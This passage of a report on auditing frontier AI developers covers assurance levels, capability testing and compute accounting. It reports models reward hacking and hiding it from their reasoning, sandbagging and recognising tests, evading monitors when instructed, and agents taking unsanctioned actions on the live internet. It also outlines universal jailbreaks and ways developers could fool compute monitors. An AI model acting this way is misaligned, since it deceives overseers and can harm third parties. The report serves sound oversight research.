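| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full internals of every model; any record, process or relevant employee; continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | The company carried out no undeclared training above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring or the hardware; collusion between several parties |
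| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident logs and inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues give one cost estimate for AAL-3 and AAL-4, although AAL-4 adds several independent audit teams and the destruction of sample chips to look for tampering. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

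For the statement about M, an AAL-1 auditor could report on its own tests of M's hacking ability but would largely rely on what the company told it for the rest. At AAL-2, the auditor could repeat some of the company's tests, confirm the committee's approval from records and interviews, and check that customers use the model it examined. The audit would need to be at AAL-3 or higher to give much evidence that the company has no more dangerous model elsewhere.

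Accountants usually offer one of two levels of assurance. For limited assurance, they do less work and report only that nothing came to their attention to suggest the claim is wrong. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to state that the claim is fair. This gives a high degree of confidence but not a guarantee.

AAL-1 resembles limited assurance in name and wording, and Brundage and colleagues concede that people in some other fields wouldn't call such a short engagement an audit. AAL-2 allows positive statements, but mainly about the parts the auditor sampled. AAL-3 seems closest to reasonable assurance about a whole company, since its conclusions should be highly likely to be true. For AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues had to look beyond accounting to the verification of arms control treaties.

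### From finding errors to finding deception

The most important step in the scheme is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. Audits at the two lower levels can catch mistakes and carelessness but are less likely to catch fraud, and more work of the same kind won't change that. If 5 percent of a company's test records contain errors, an auditor who checks 60 at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But if a manager has removed one damning test from the records, the auditor could check every remaining entry without finding it.

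To detect deception, an auditor needs evidence that the company can't secretly edit. At AAL-3, this evidence comes from continuous monitoring and from accounts of how the company used its computing hardware. But Brundage and colleagues say that someone who expects the company to exploit every opportunity to cheat shouldn't rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 adds unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers who report hidden computing, and teams that attack the verification system itself.

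The scheme is less clear about deception by the model. Brundage and colleagues list investigating sandbagging among the methods for AAL-2, which gives auditors gray-box access. Taylor and colleagues' blue team worked under roughly those conditions in its first phase and misjudged four of five models. AAL-2 auditors would have months rather than days, but until they have a reliable way to detect sandbagging, their finding of a low score on M's hacking test would remain open to doubt.

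### Are the levels ready, and has anyone calibrated them?

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by early to mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting intellectual property and standardizing methods. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, with large investments.

The date for AAL-2 has passed. The Gemini trial made progress on protecting secrets, but only for a small model and a narrower test than AAL-2 requires. Auditing methods look further behind, since AuditBench found that tools that worked on some models were useless or harmful on others. The date for AAL-3 also looks optimistic. AAL-3 requires white-box access to every model a company has, and enclaves for the largest models don't yet exist, so auditors would probably have to work inside the company.

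Calibrating the levels would mean measuring how often the conclusions at each one are wrong. Brundage and colleagues drew on precedents from other industries and attached no error rates to their levels. Researchers could measure these rates with auditing games by hiding known problems, giving different teams the access and time that each level allows, and counting the misses and false alarms. But Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate such rates. AuditBench has many more models, yet the agent's average success ranged from 51 percent on the easiest type to 22 percent on the hardest, so a rate measured on one type may not hold for another. These games also test only what auditors notice about models. A company would have to let someone remove a log or backdate an approval to test whether an AAL-2 auditor would notice.

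## Auditing models and the systems built around them

The release statement first says that the developer tested whether M could help with cyberattacks and that M stayed below the danger threshold. Suppose the auditor asks for the details and receives a short file. It says that M would reach the threshold if it completed a simulated break-in at a company without human help, a task that would take an expert about 20 hours. The developer gave M ten attempts, each using up to 10 million tokens, and M failed every time. M solved 90 of 200 shorter hacking exercises.

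To check this, the auditor specifies the exact version of M and its configuration, defines the threat and the threshold, and draws out M's best performance. It then reruns some of the company's tests, attacks the safeguards, and compares the system it tested with the one customers use.

### Version, threat and threshold

The name "M" is too vague to identify what is being tested, so the auditor has to write down the checkpoint, the settings that control how long M reasons before answering, the standing instructions, the filters and the harness. A harness is the software that lets a model carry out a task, including its prompts, tools, memory and rules for retrying after an error. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), a harness that saves progress and retries failed steps may let a model finish a task that it never finishes with a simpler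 harness.

Auditors usually need to test a model in at least two configurations. They test it without safeguards to learn what it could do for a thief who copied the weights or a customer who got past the filters, and with safeguards to learn what an ordinary customer can get. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving cybersecurity and biosafety testers both configurations, and giving outside evaluators early checkpoints. Because training may continue after an early checkpoint, auditors should repeat at least some tests on the final version.

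An auditor can't tell from the release statement which configuration stayed below the threshold. If the developer tested M only with its filters on, M may have stayed below the threshold only because of the filters, and the auditor has to concentrate on attacking them.

The next step is to define the threat: who is attacking, what they want to break into, and how much money, skill and time they have. Published thresholds often leave much of this open. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI says in the accompanying *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to use them to attack many well-defended systems, without a human directing each step. Testing for that requires deciding how many systems count as many and how much protection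 makes a system well defended. These decisions could change whether a model meets the threshold.

The auditor then checks whether the exercises match the threat. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model breaks into a small simulated environment to find a hidden string of characters. In a cyber range, it attacks a whole simulated network, from first access to final goal. The security firm Irregular instead gives models current off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on its easy challenges rose from 14 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, to 63 percent with Astra, and on medium challenges from 15 to 30 percent. Sol did about equally well on both, so a label such as "medium" may be a poor guide to how hard a challenge is for a particular model.

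M's 200 short exercises have a similar weakness. Solving all of them would not show whether M can manage a 20-hour break-in. The case for the developer's claim therefore depends on the ten long attempts.

### Drawing out the model's best performance

Elicitation is the effort put into getting a model to show its full ability. It matters because a failure may mean only that the testers set M up badly, whereas a single genuine success proves that M can complete the break-in. A capability test therefore gives a lower bound on what a model can do.

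A low token limit is a common cause of low scores. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on hacking exercises under different token limits and recorded how long a task, measured in human working time, each model could complete 80 percent of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours for the best recent models.

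Testers used low limits to keep tests affordable. AISI also notes that until recently a larger budget rarely changed the result, because models lost track of long tasks or couldn't recover from mistakes. Newer models use the extra tokens better. The longest tasks also need the most tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the hardest part of a test first. AISI has a cyber range that would take an expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. M had 10 million, so its ten failures are weak evidence that it can't do the task.

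Missing tools can have the same effect. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber exercises when the harness condensed earlier work into a summary the model could keep using. Without that feature, testers would have underestimated the model, and an attacker could build a better harness than the testers did.

A test can also be too easy to measure the limit of a model's ability. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI also worried that Astra had already seen the answers, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

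The clearest way to tell whether a model has had enough elicitation is to raise its token budget until the score stops improving. AISI found such a plateau on a set of health questions, where a model has little way to check its own work. A larger budget helps more in hacking, because the model can see whether an attack worked and try again. On AISI's own cyber exercises, models solved some tasks only with 50 million tokens, and the newest models were still improving beyond 100 million. Where no plateau appears, the auditor has to report the score as a minimum.

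OpenAI also suggests considering what a real attacker could afford. If M completed the break-in once in 50 attempts and each attempt cost $200, a successful break-in would cost about $10,000. Many criminals could pay that, so even a 2 percent success rate could be dangerous. OpenAI warns that assuming an unrealistically large budget can exaggerate the danger, which is another reason to define the attacker before testing.

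### When the scoring rule decides the result

A score is a lower bound only if the successes are real. Models sometimes get credit by exploiting a flaw in the test or breaking its rules, which evaluators call cheating or reward hacking.

METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon therefore depended on how it counted the runs in which Sol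 cheated.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given; far beyond what the tasks measure reliably |

Each rule has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol couldn't have solved the task honestly, and nobody knows whether that's true. Counting it as success gives credit for a skill the task wasn't designed to measure. Leaving it out removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the interval became so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust.

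If M had produced these results and its threshold were a time horizon of 20 hours, the developer could truthfully say that M stayed below the threshold under METR's usual rule, but M would be far above it under either of the other rules. Hacking tests are even harder to score, because a model that breaks into the test software has shown some hacking ability, even if not the kind the test was meant to measure. The auditor should choose the rule before seeing the results, but should also publish the scores under the alternatives. If the scores fall on different sides of the threshold, the auditor shouldn't report that M stayed below it.

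METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and couldn't fully automate AI research. But it based this conclusion partly on the long-term trend in AI and partly on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, the company it was examining.

Sol is an extreme case of a common problem. In METR's earlier test of GPT-5.4, removing successes that came from reward hacking cut the estimate from roughly 13 hours to about 6, according to OpenAI. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in its analysis tried to cheat, unprompted, in some of its cyber exercises. The rates in AISI's chart, as reported by The Decoder, range from 7.8 percent of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. The true rates may be higher because AISI detected the attempts with an AI monitor that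 can miss some. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more, and AISI thinks the way a company trains its models has a large effect.

### Rerunning the company's tests

After looking for abilities the company missed, the auditor has to check the results it reported. Rerunning everything would take too long, so Brundage and colleagues propose reproducing a sample.

The auditor should draw the sample itself from the complete list of exercises. Suppose it picks 40 of M's 200 short exercises at random and runs them on the same checkpoint with the same settings. The company reported a score of 45 percent, so the auditor would expect about 18 successes. Models don't give the same answer every time, and any count from roughly 12 to 24 would be compatible with the reported score. The auditor can therefore detect a badly wrong figure but not a small exaggeration. It learns more by comparing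 its result with the company's on each exercise than by comparing the totals.

The auditor also needs to read the run transcripts. As AISI points out, a pass rate doesn't show how a model solved a task, and it can hide software bugs. M might have failed one exercise because a file was missing and another because it refused to take part. The company would count both as failures, although neither would show a lack of skill. If the developer's ten long attempts failed because the simulated network kept crashing, rerunning them in the same broken environment would produce ten more failures, which would seem to confirm the original result.

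Some tests are too expensive for an outsider to repeat. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained them further to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make them. It asked outside assessors to review its methods and results because few organizations outside the major AI companies could run such an experiment. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response to their recommendations. Reviewers can find weaknesses in a method this way, but they rely on the company's data.

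The auditor also has to keep its exercises out of M's training data. Brundage and colleagues want companies to agree not to view, keep or train on the auditor's questions without consent. They also suggest planting distinctive text among the questions, so auditors can later check whether a model has learned it.

### Attacking the safeguards

If M can carry out the break-in with its safeguards off, the developer can still argue that the safeguards will stop customers from using it that way. The auditor then has to attack the safeguards as a determined criminal would. Sending M a few hundred openly malicious requests and counting refusals would test the safeguards against only the least skilled attackers.

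OpenAI's account of AISI's work on GPT-5.5 shows how testers' skill affects what an audit finds. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past a model's safeguards that works across many requests. It got the model to produce forbidden cyber content for the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model used tools. The experts also built a harness that applied the method automatically. A tester who tried only simple prompts could have concluded that the same safeguards were strong.

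An auditor's report should therefore state how skilled the attackers were, how long they worked and how much money they could spend. When the attackers find a weakness, the company usually tries to fix it, and the auditor tests again. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds against new models and creates new attacks. Both are necessary, since a model's success in blocking old attacks is little evidence that it will block new ones.

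### What finding nothing proves

Suppose the auditor makes 300 attempts to get forbidden help from M and every one fails. Statistically, this result supports a weaker conclusion than "the safeguards work."

Let *p* be the chance that the safeguards fail on any one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval for *p* is the largest value that would still produce a clean result at least 5 percent of the time. The auditor finds it by solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For small values of *p*, the answer is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

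With 300 clean attempts, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1 percent. The real rate may be much lower or even zero, but the test can't rule out 1 percent. At that rate, a million similar attempts after release would produce 10,000 failures. To lower the limit to ten in a million, the auditor would need about 300,000 clean attempts.

The developer's ten failed break-ins look like even weaker evidence. The shortcut is inaccurate for so few attempts, but the full equation gives an upper limit of 26 percent. Even with the developer's small budget and harness, M might succeed in about one of every four attempts.

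Attempts can easily fail to be independent. If an auditor tries ten prompts 30 times each, but M almost always responds to the same prompt in the same way, the 300 attempts provide little more information than ten would, and the limit is again close to 26 percent.

The attempts also have to resemble how people use the model after release, because the calculation gives a failure rate only for requests like the auditor's. If the auditor wrote short requests in English and customers hold long conversations in Hindi or let M operate a computer for hours, the 1 percent limit doesn't apply to those uses. The auditor could draw test cases from records of real use, but a newly released model has few such records, and they may contain little serious crime.

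Even a perfect sample of ordinary use wouldn't show how well safeguards hold up against attackers who adapt, changing their approach after each refusal and keeping whatever works. Safeguards that fail on one request in 100,000 may be excellent against people who stumble on a failure. But once an attacker finds a universal jailbreak, the safeguards fail on nearly all of that attacker's requests, and other people can copy the method. For deliberate misuse, the time and skill experts needed to find a working attack are therefore more informative than the percentage of requests M refused.

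### Tests that the model recognizes

A test also stops resembling real use if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. Models increasingly show signs of recognizing tests. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent in one of its closed test environments had worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its human operators.

Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by creating a situation in which high scores might lead the developer to remove abilities from the model or block its release. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 still scored between 99.6 and 100 percent, which showed little sign of sandbagging. But in 52 percent of these samples, Apollo Research found at least moderate signs in the model's written reasoning that it recognized a test, compared with none in the comparison samples. The scores are therefore reassuring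 about the model's behavior in this test but weaker evidence of how it would behave in a situation it took to be real.

A model's response can also depend on who appears to be asking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes experiments in which the nonprofit Transluce kept the task the same and changed only the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning, but newer ones did not.

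Auditors have relied on a model's written reasoning to tell whether it lacks a skill or isn't trying, but this is becoming less reliable. AISI found that when models cheated, they often didn't mention it in their reasoning. When asked afterward, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. OpenAI says that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's and less likely to contain incriminating information. In tests where OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, the model could underperform without the monitors noticing. OpenAI stresses that it had told the model to do this, and its other tests found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules.

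These two findings are hard to interpret together because Astra may behave better than Sol, or its bad behavior may be harder to see. METR raised the second possibility in June, before Astra's release. METR was partly reassured because OpenAI had detected and reported Sol's misconduct, and said it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

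One response is to examine what models do in real use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behavior when it hasn't detected that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that reviewing random conversations doesn't help anticipate new problems. Both points seem right. Samples of real use can show whether M behaves as it did in the audit, but auditors should find out whether M can carry out a cyberattack before one happens.

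Making the tests more realistic can also be dangerous. In 2026, AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organizations. An auditor testing M for hacking ability therefore has to isolate it from the outside world, but that isolation may help M detect the test.

### Comparing the tested system with the one in use

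By this stage the auditor may have tested several versions of M, none of them identical to the product. It tested one version with no filters and a huge budget, while customers get filters, usage limits and perhaps other tools. The auditor has to state which results also apply to the product.

Results from the version without safeguards usually still indicate what M could do if its safeguards failed. Results about the safeguards apply to the public system only if it has the same safeguards. The auditor should therefore check that the tested and public systems use the same underlying model, compare their settings, and repeat a few tests through an ordinary customer account.

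The comparison should cover every way of accessing M. Suppose the filters that the auditor attacked protect the public chat service, but business customers who connect their own software to M can turn one of them off. The auditor's finding would apply to the chat service but not to those customers. The developer might also raise the limit on how long M can work on a task. AISI's results suggest this could greatly increase what M can accomplish, even though it changes no weights or filters.

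Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to lapse or lose status automatically when such conditions change. They admit that nobody has agreed on how large a change should trigger a new review. Until there is a general rule, the auditor can list specific triggers in its report, such as a new tool, a higher token limit or a weaker filter.

### What the auditor can report about M

The auditor can confirm that the ten attempts took place, which checkpoint and budget they used, and that M failed each time. It can also confirm that the score on the short exercises is roughly right. If M completes the break-in even once without cheating, the auditor can confirm that M has the ability, which makes the developer's claim false.

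If M keeps failing, the auditor can at most show that the claim is probably true. If the auditor removes the safeguards, improves the harness, raises the budget to 100 million tokens and sees 30 independent failures, it has much better evidence than the developer had. But those results are still consistent with a success rate of up to 9.5 percent per attempt. At that rate, a criminal who made 20 attempts would have about an 86 percent chance of succeeding at least once. More failed attempts would lower the upper limit, as would evidence that M always gets stuck at the same early step. The auditor can similarly show that the safeguards would probably stop attackers with a stated level of skill, time and money.

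A fair conclusion would be more limited than the developer's sentence: "We found no evidence that this version of M can complete a 20-hour break-in with the tools and budget we gave it, but our tests cannot rule out occasional success." A hospital or an insurer could use that conclusion.

No amount of testing can establish what M will do with tools that don't exist yet, or prove that M behaves the same way when it doesn't recognize a test. Testing also can't show whether a 20-hour break-in is a sensible danger threshold, how much computing power the developer used to train M, or whether the developer used the same hardware to build a more dangerous model that the auditor never saw.

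## Auditing computing hardware and how it is used

An auditor has to examine the developer's computing hardware and the records of its use to check the reported amount of computing power used to train M, and to look for training or internal use that the developer hasn't declared. This kind of audit can also check whether an intruder could physically reach the machines that hold the weights.

The main technique is compute accounting, which Brundage and colleagues define as systematically tracking computing power to verify that a company used it as described, and to reduce uncertainty about undisclosed training or large-scale use. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat it more like bookkeeping, where the auditor estimates how much computing the chips supplied, adds up what the declared work needed, and asks about the difference. Their paper, which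 Brundage co-wrote, sets a stricter standard than most company audits would need because it concerns treaties between rival states that may go to great lengths to cheat.

### Two estimates of one training run

Suppose M's developer reports that training M took 4.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. It tells the auditor that M is a dense model with 400 billion parameters (weights), trained on 20 trillion tokens using 20,000 chips for 90 days.

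A dense model uses every parameter on every token, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training therefore needs roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. For M, this is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the reported figure is consistent with the declared design. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, as many now do, the auditor counts only those.

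The auditor can also estimate computation from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips in a cluster by the peak speed of each chip, utilization, and time. Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves, and it is well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If each chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second and utilization is 40 percent, 20,000 chips supply about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days.

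That is 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP more than the declared run needed. The developer may have spent the rest on failed runs and experiments, or on a second model. The size of the remainder matters because, under the EU's AI Act, a model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Whether the auditor can rule out a second run above that threshold depends on utilization.

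| Utilization | Supplied by the cluster | Left after the declared run | Room for a second run above 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 5.4 × 10^25 | 0.6 × 10^25 | No |
| 40% | 6.2 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 45% | 7.0 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^25 | Yes, even for two |

An auditor who knows only that utilization was between 35 and 45 percent can't tell whether the cluster had room for a second run. The uncertainty can be much larger in practice, since Baker and colleagues report that utilization ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent depending on the work, the hardware and the software, although about 50 percent is common in training. At 31 percent utilization, M's declared run would have used all the computing the cluster supplied, so a developer hiding a second run could claim that its software ran slowly.

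The auditor also has to count operations the same way on both sides of the comparison. During training, chips often recalculate intermediate results because that is faster than fetching them from memory. The formula with the factor of six leaves out these repeated operations. If the auditor's utilization figure includes them, part of the remainder will be an accounting error.

Reporting rules don't require enough precision to settle the matter. The European Commission (2025) describes a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate in its guidelines for general-purpose models. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, developers may use either as long as the error stays within 30 percent. For M, 30 percent is 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP, which is larger than the threshold itself. The developer could also do the arithmetic correctly but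 report too low a figure by leaving out required work. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning among the work that developers have to include.

### Narrowing the gap with records

Baker and colleagues suggest assuming that the declared work ran efficiently and making the developer explain the remaining chip-hours, so that it can't blame slow software for them. M's cluster ran for 43.2 million chip-hours. The declared run needs 29.6 million of them at 45 percent utilization. The other 13.6 million equal 28 days of work by the whole cluster, enough for a second run of 10^25 FLOP, which would take about 13 days. This approach can be unfair to an honest developer with inefficient software, so Baker and colleagues want the assumed utilization to be achievable in practice.

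The auditor can then look for the missing days in the logs of the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips. Suppose the logs show 70 days of M's training, 12 days of small experiments and 8 days when the cluster was idle for repairs. Even at 45 percent utilization, the 12 days of experiments could supply only 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP, too little for a second training run above the threshold.

But the developer keeps these logs and could have altered them. The cluster may have been in use during the repairs, or M's training may have run at 45 percent utilization and taken only 62 days, with other work filling the remaining eight. Either possibility would leave room for a second run. The auditor therefore needs evidence that the chips logged as idle were idle, and that M's training ran as slowly as the logs indicate.

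Companies other than the developer hold some useful records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers calculate each customer's total computing use from allocation logs, bills and usage records. A developer can't easily edit a provider's invoices, though some providers have invested in the developers they serve. Customers can split their work among several providers, so providers would probably need to share information for the proposal to work.

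Purchase records help the auditor establish how many chips a developer has. If M's developer bought 24,000 and the cluster contains 20,000, the auditor should ask about the other 4,000. Those chips could supply 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40 percent utilization, enough for a second run above the threshold.

A large amount of unexplained computing use isn't suspicious in itself, especially across a whole company. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2024 went to experiments, not to training runs or serving customers. An auditor of a company like this would have to examine thousands of small jobs to account for how most of the hardware was used.

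### What electricity use reveals

Electricity readings can show whether M's cluster was idle during the eight days of repairs, because working chips draw much more power. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modeling. Software that also used data on network traffic and chip activity identified training with 95 percent accuracy on a research dataset, but accuracy falls when a company spreads training across providers.

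Estimating FLOP from electricity use is also unreliable. The energy a chip uses per operation depends on the kind of operation, how much data is moved, and the chip's clock speed and temperature. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, throughput varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day. An auditor can measure a whole data center's electricity use with a few ordinary meters, but then has to subtract what cooling and other equipment use. Measuring each chip is more precise but may require redesigned servers. Baker and colleagues add that someone may have to look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators.

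Recent experiments address a simpler question, whether a cluster that is supposed to be running finished models is secretly training one. Training makes power use rise and fall in a regular pattern, because thousands of chips repeat the same cycle of calculating and exchanging results. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) searched for this pattern in simulated power readings. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method caught at least 96 percent of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The most effective evasion strategy was to vary the amount of work in each cycle drastically, which hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87 percent of these runs. In small-scale tests, the strategy also required 93 to 267 percent more computing to train an equally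 good model.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a sensor on a power cable to measure the current supplied to real chips. He trained a monitor on recordings of permitted work so that it would flag anything that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes in which he hid model training among permitted work, typically within three seconds. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, monitors on 20,000 separate chips could produce more than 2,000 false alarms an hour. A dishonest operator could also defeat the monitor by training a model while the auditor recorded the "permitted" work, because the monitor would then accept training as normal.

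These results are promising for clusters that serve customers, but they help less with M's cluster. The developer openly used that cluster for training, so a monitor that detects training would raise an alarm whether the developer was training one model or two.

### Rerunning parts of the training

To check that M's training took as long as the logs indicate, the auditor can repeat part of the training. In a procedure called proof of learning, the developer saves checkpoints throughout training, along with the settings and the exact order of the data. The auditor picks pairs of neighboring checkpoints, loads the earlier one, repeats the training between them and compares the result with the later one. Repeating the training on the same kind of hardware also shows how fast the original training could have run.

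Suppose M's training record has 1,000 such segments. Repeating ten would take about 1 percent of the original computation, or two weeks on 1,000 chips at 40 percent utilization. To protect the developer's data, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes rerunning them on a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips that both sides have vetted, with no outside connection.

The repeated segment never matches the original exactly, because small hardware differences accumulate. The auditor therefore has to accept any result that is close enough, which a forger can exploit. Shavit cites attacks that fooled the original procedure, which researchers designed for ownership disputes, and he thinks an audit is harder to protect. The forger in an ownership dispute is an outsider who lacks the real training record, whereas the forger in an audit would be the developer, who has that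 record and might use more computing power on the forgery than on the training itself.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) makes forgery harder in two ways. The developer commits in advance to the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training. The auditor can also test whether a given example was really in the data, because a model does unusually well on examples it has just seen. These checks caught every attack then known from the proof-of-learning literature, but they might not catch a new one.

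Shavit would like developers to commit to their training data before training starts, but this is difficult in many forms of reinforcement learning because the model generates the data during training.

Even a perfect proof of a model's training would show only that the declared run took place, so an auditor looking for undeclared runs needs traces of everything the chips did.

### Records made by the chips

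Shavit proposes having the chips produce these traces. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would pause the chip's work, save the part of the model then in memory, and store a hash of it. The developer would later have to match every hash to a declared training run, and any hash without a match would be evidence of an undeclared run.

A developer with physical access to its chips could tamper with them, so inspectors would need to examine a random sample. Shavit calculates how many chips they would need to examine for a 90 percent chance of catching a large hidden run within 30 days of its end. Even with perfect efficiency, a run of about 10^25 FLOP that lasts a year needs at least 314 of the leading chips of 2023. If the developer owns 100,000 chips, roughly one in 300 would carry a trace of the run, and inspecting 771 a year would be enough. To catch runs the size of GPT-3, which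 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, inspectors would need to examine about 24,300 a year. His guarantee covers only runs at least twice as large as the chosen limit, because a snapshot taken before a run reaches the limit can't show that the run exceeded it.

Such a system needs chips that run only approved software and can sign their own records. This extends the attestation used in secure enclaves. Several chipmakers have built or announced such features, but Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could hack current versions. In 2023, Shavit noted that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features.

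An alternative is to monitor the connections around the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that hashes and timestamps all data entering and leaving a data center. The developer would later have to show that its declared work produced exactly this traffic. So far the device exists only as a schematic design.

None of these systems is ready for an audit that has to withstand deliberate cheating. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists proof of learning and the verification of computing workloads as unsolved. Baker and colleagues concluded that developers could probably get around chip-based and external monitoring until researchers made substantial progress. They thought interviews and whistleblower programs could provide some assurance much sooner, though nobody knows how well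 these would work against a small, loyal group. Audits at AAL-3 and AAL-4 would depend on the unfinished technology. For now, an auditor of M would mostly have to compare ordinary records from different sources and interview the engineers who ran the cluster.

### Physical access to the weights

The machine list that the auditor compiles for compute accounting also shows where someone could steal M. Stored at two bytes per parameter, M's weights take up 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Brundage and colleagues warn that physical access to hardware could be a weak point even when a company's online defenses are good.

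The auditor can visit a sample of sites, compare serial numbers with the inventory, and check who can enter and whether anyone tracks the drives that leave. The visits should include rented data centers and any customer site that holds a copy of M. Compute accounting helps little if someone steals M, because the thief can run M on hardware the auditor has no reason to examine.

### What compute accounting can miss

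The most obvious gap is hardware that the auditor doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues note that a cheater will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection, so monitoring one cluster perfectly achieves little if the developer can secretly rent another. Even a declared run may use several sites. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the company trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters because no single one was large enough.

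Shavit proposes an international register of chip owners. He considers it feasible because fewer than two dozen factories could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. Only governments could run such a register, so a private auditor has to look for signs of unknown hardware in purchase orders, leases, payments and interviews.

A developer could also disguise a large training run as many small ones, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that the auditor can check. But ordinary fine-tuning also starts from trained weights, so the auditor would still have to trace which runs built on earlier ones and add up the computing power they used.

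Some dangerous work needs so little computing that auditors could not detect it by accounting for computing use. By the formula, training M further on 10 billion tokens of successful hacking would take 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which M's cluster could supply in 50 minutes. Internal use is also easier to hide than training. At only 10 percent utilization, 1,000 chips running a model of M's size could generate about 11 billion tokens a day.

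Developers can also save computing through distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Suppose M generates a trillion tokens and a developer uses them to train a model with 30 billion parameters. Generating the text takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP and training takes about 1.8 × 10^23, so the total is less than a tenth of the EU threshold. The new model may inherit abilities that took far more computing to create. If the outputs came from another company's model, the developer's own hardware records wouldn't show that earlier computing.

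### Compute thresholds as a measure of risk

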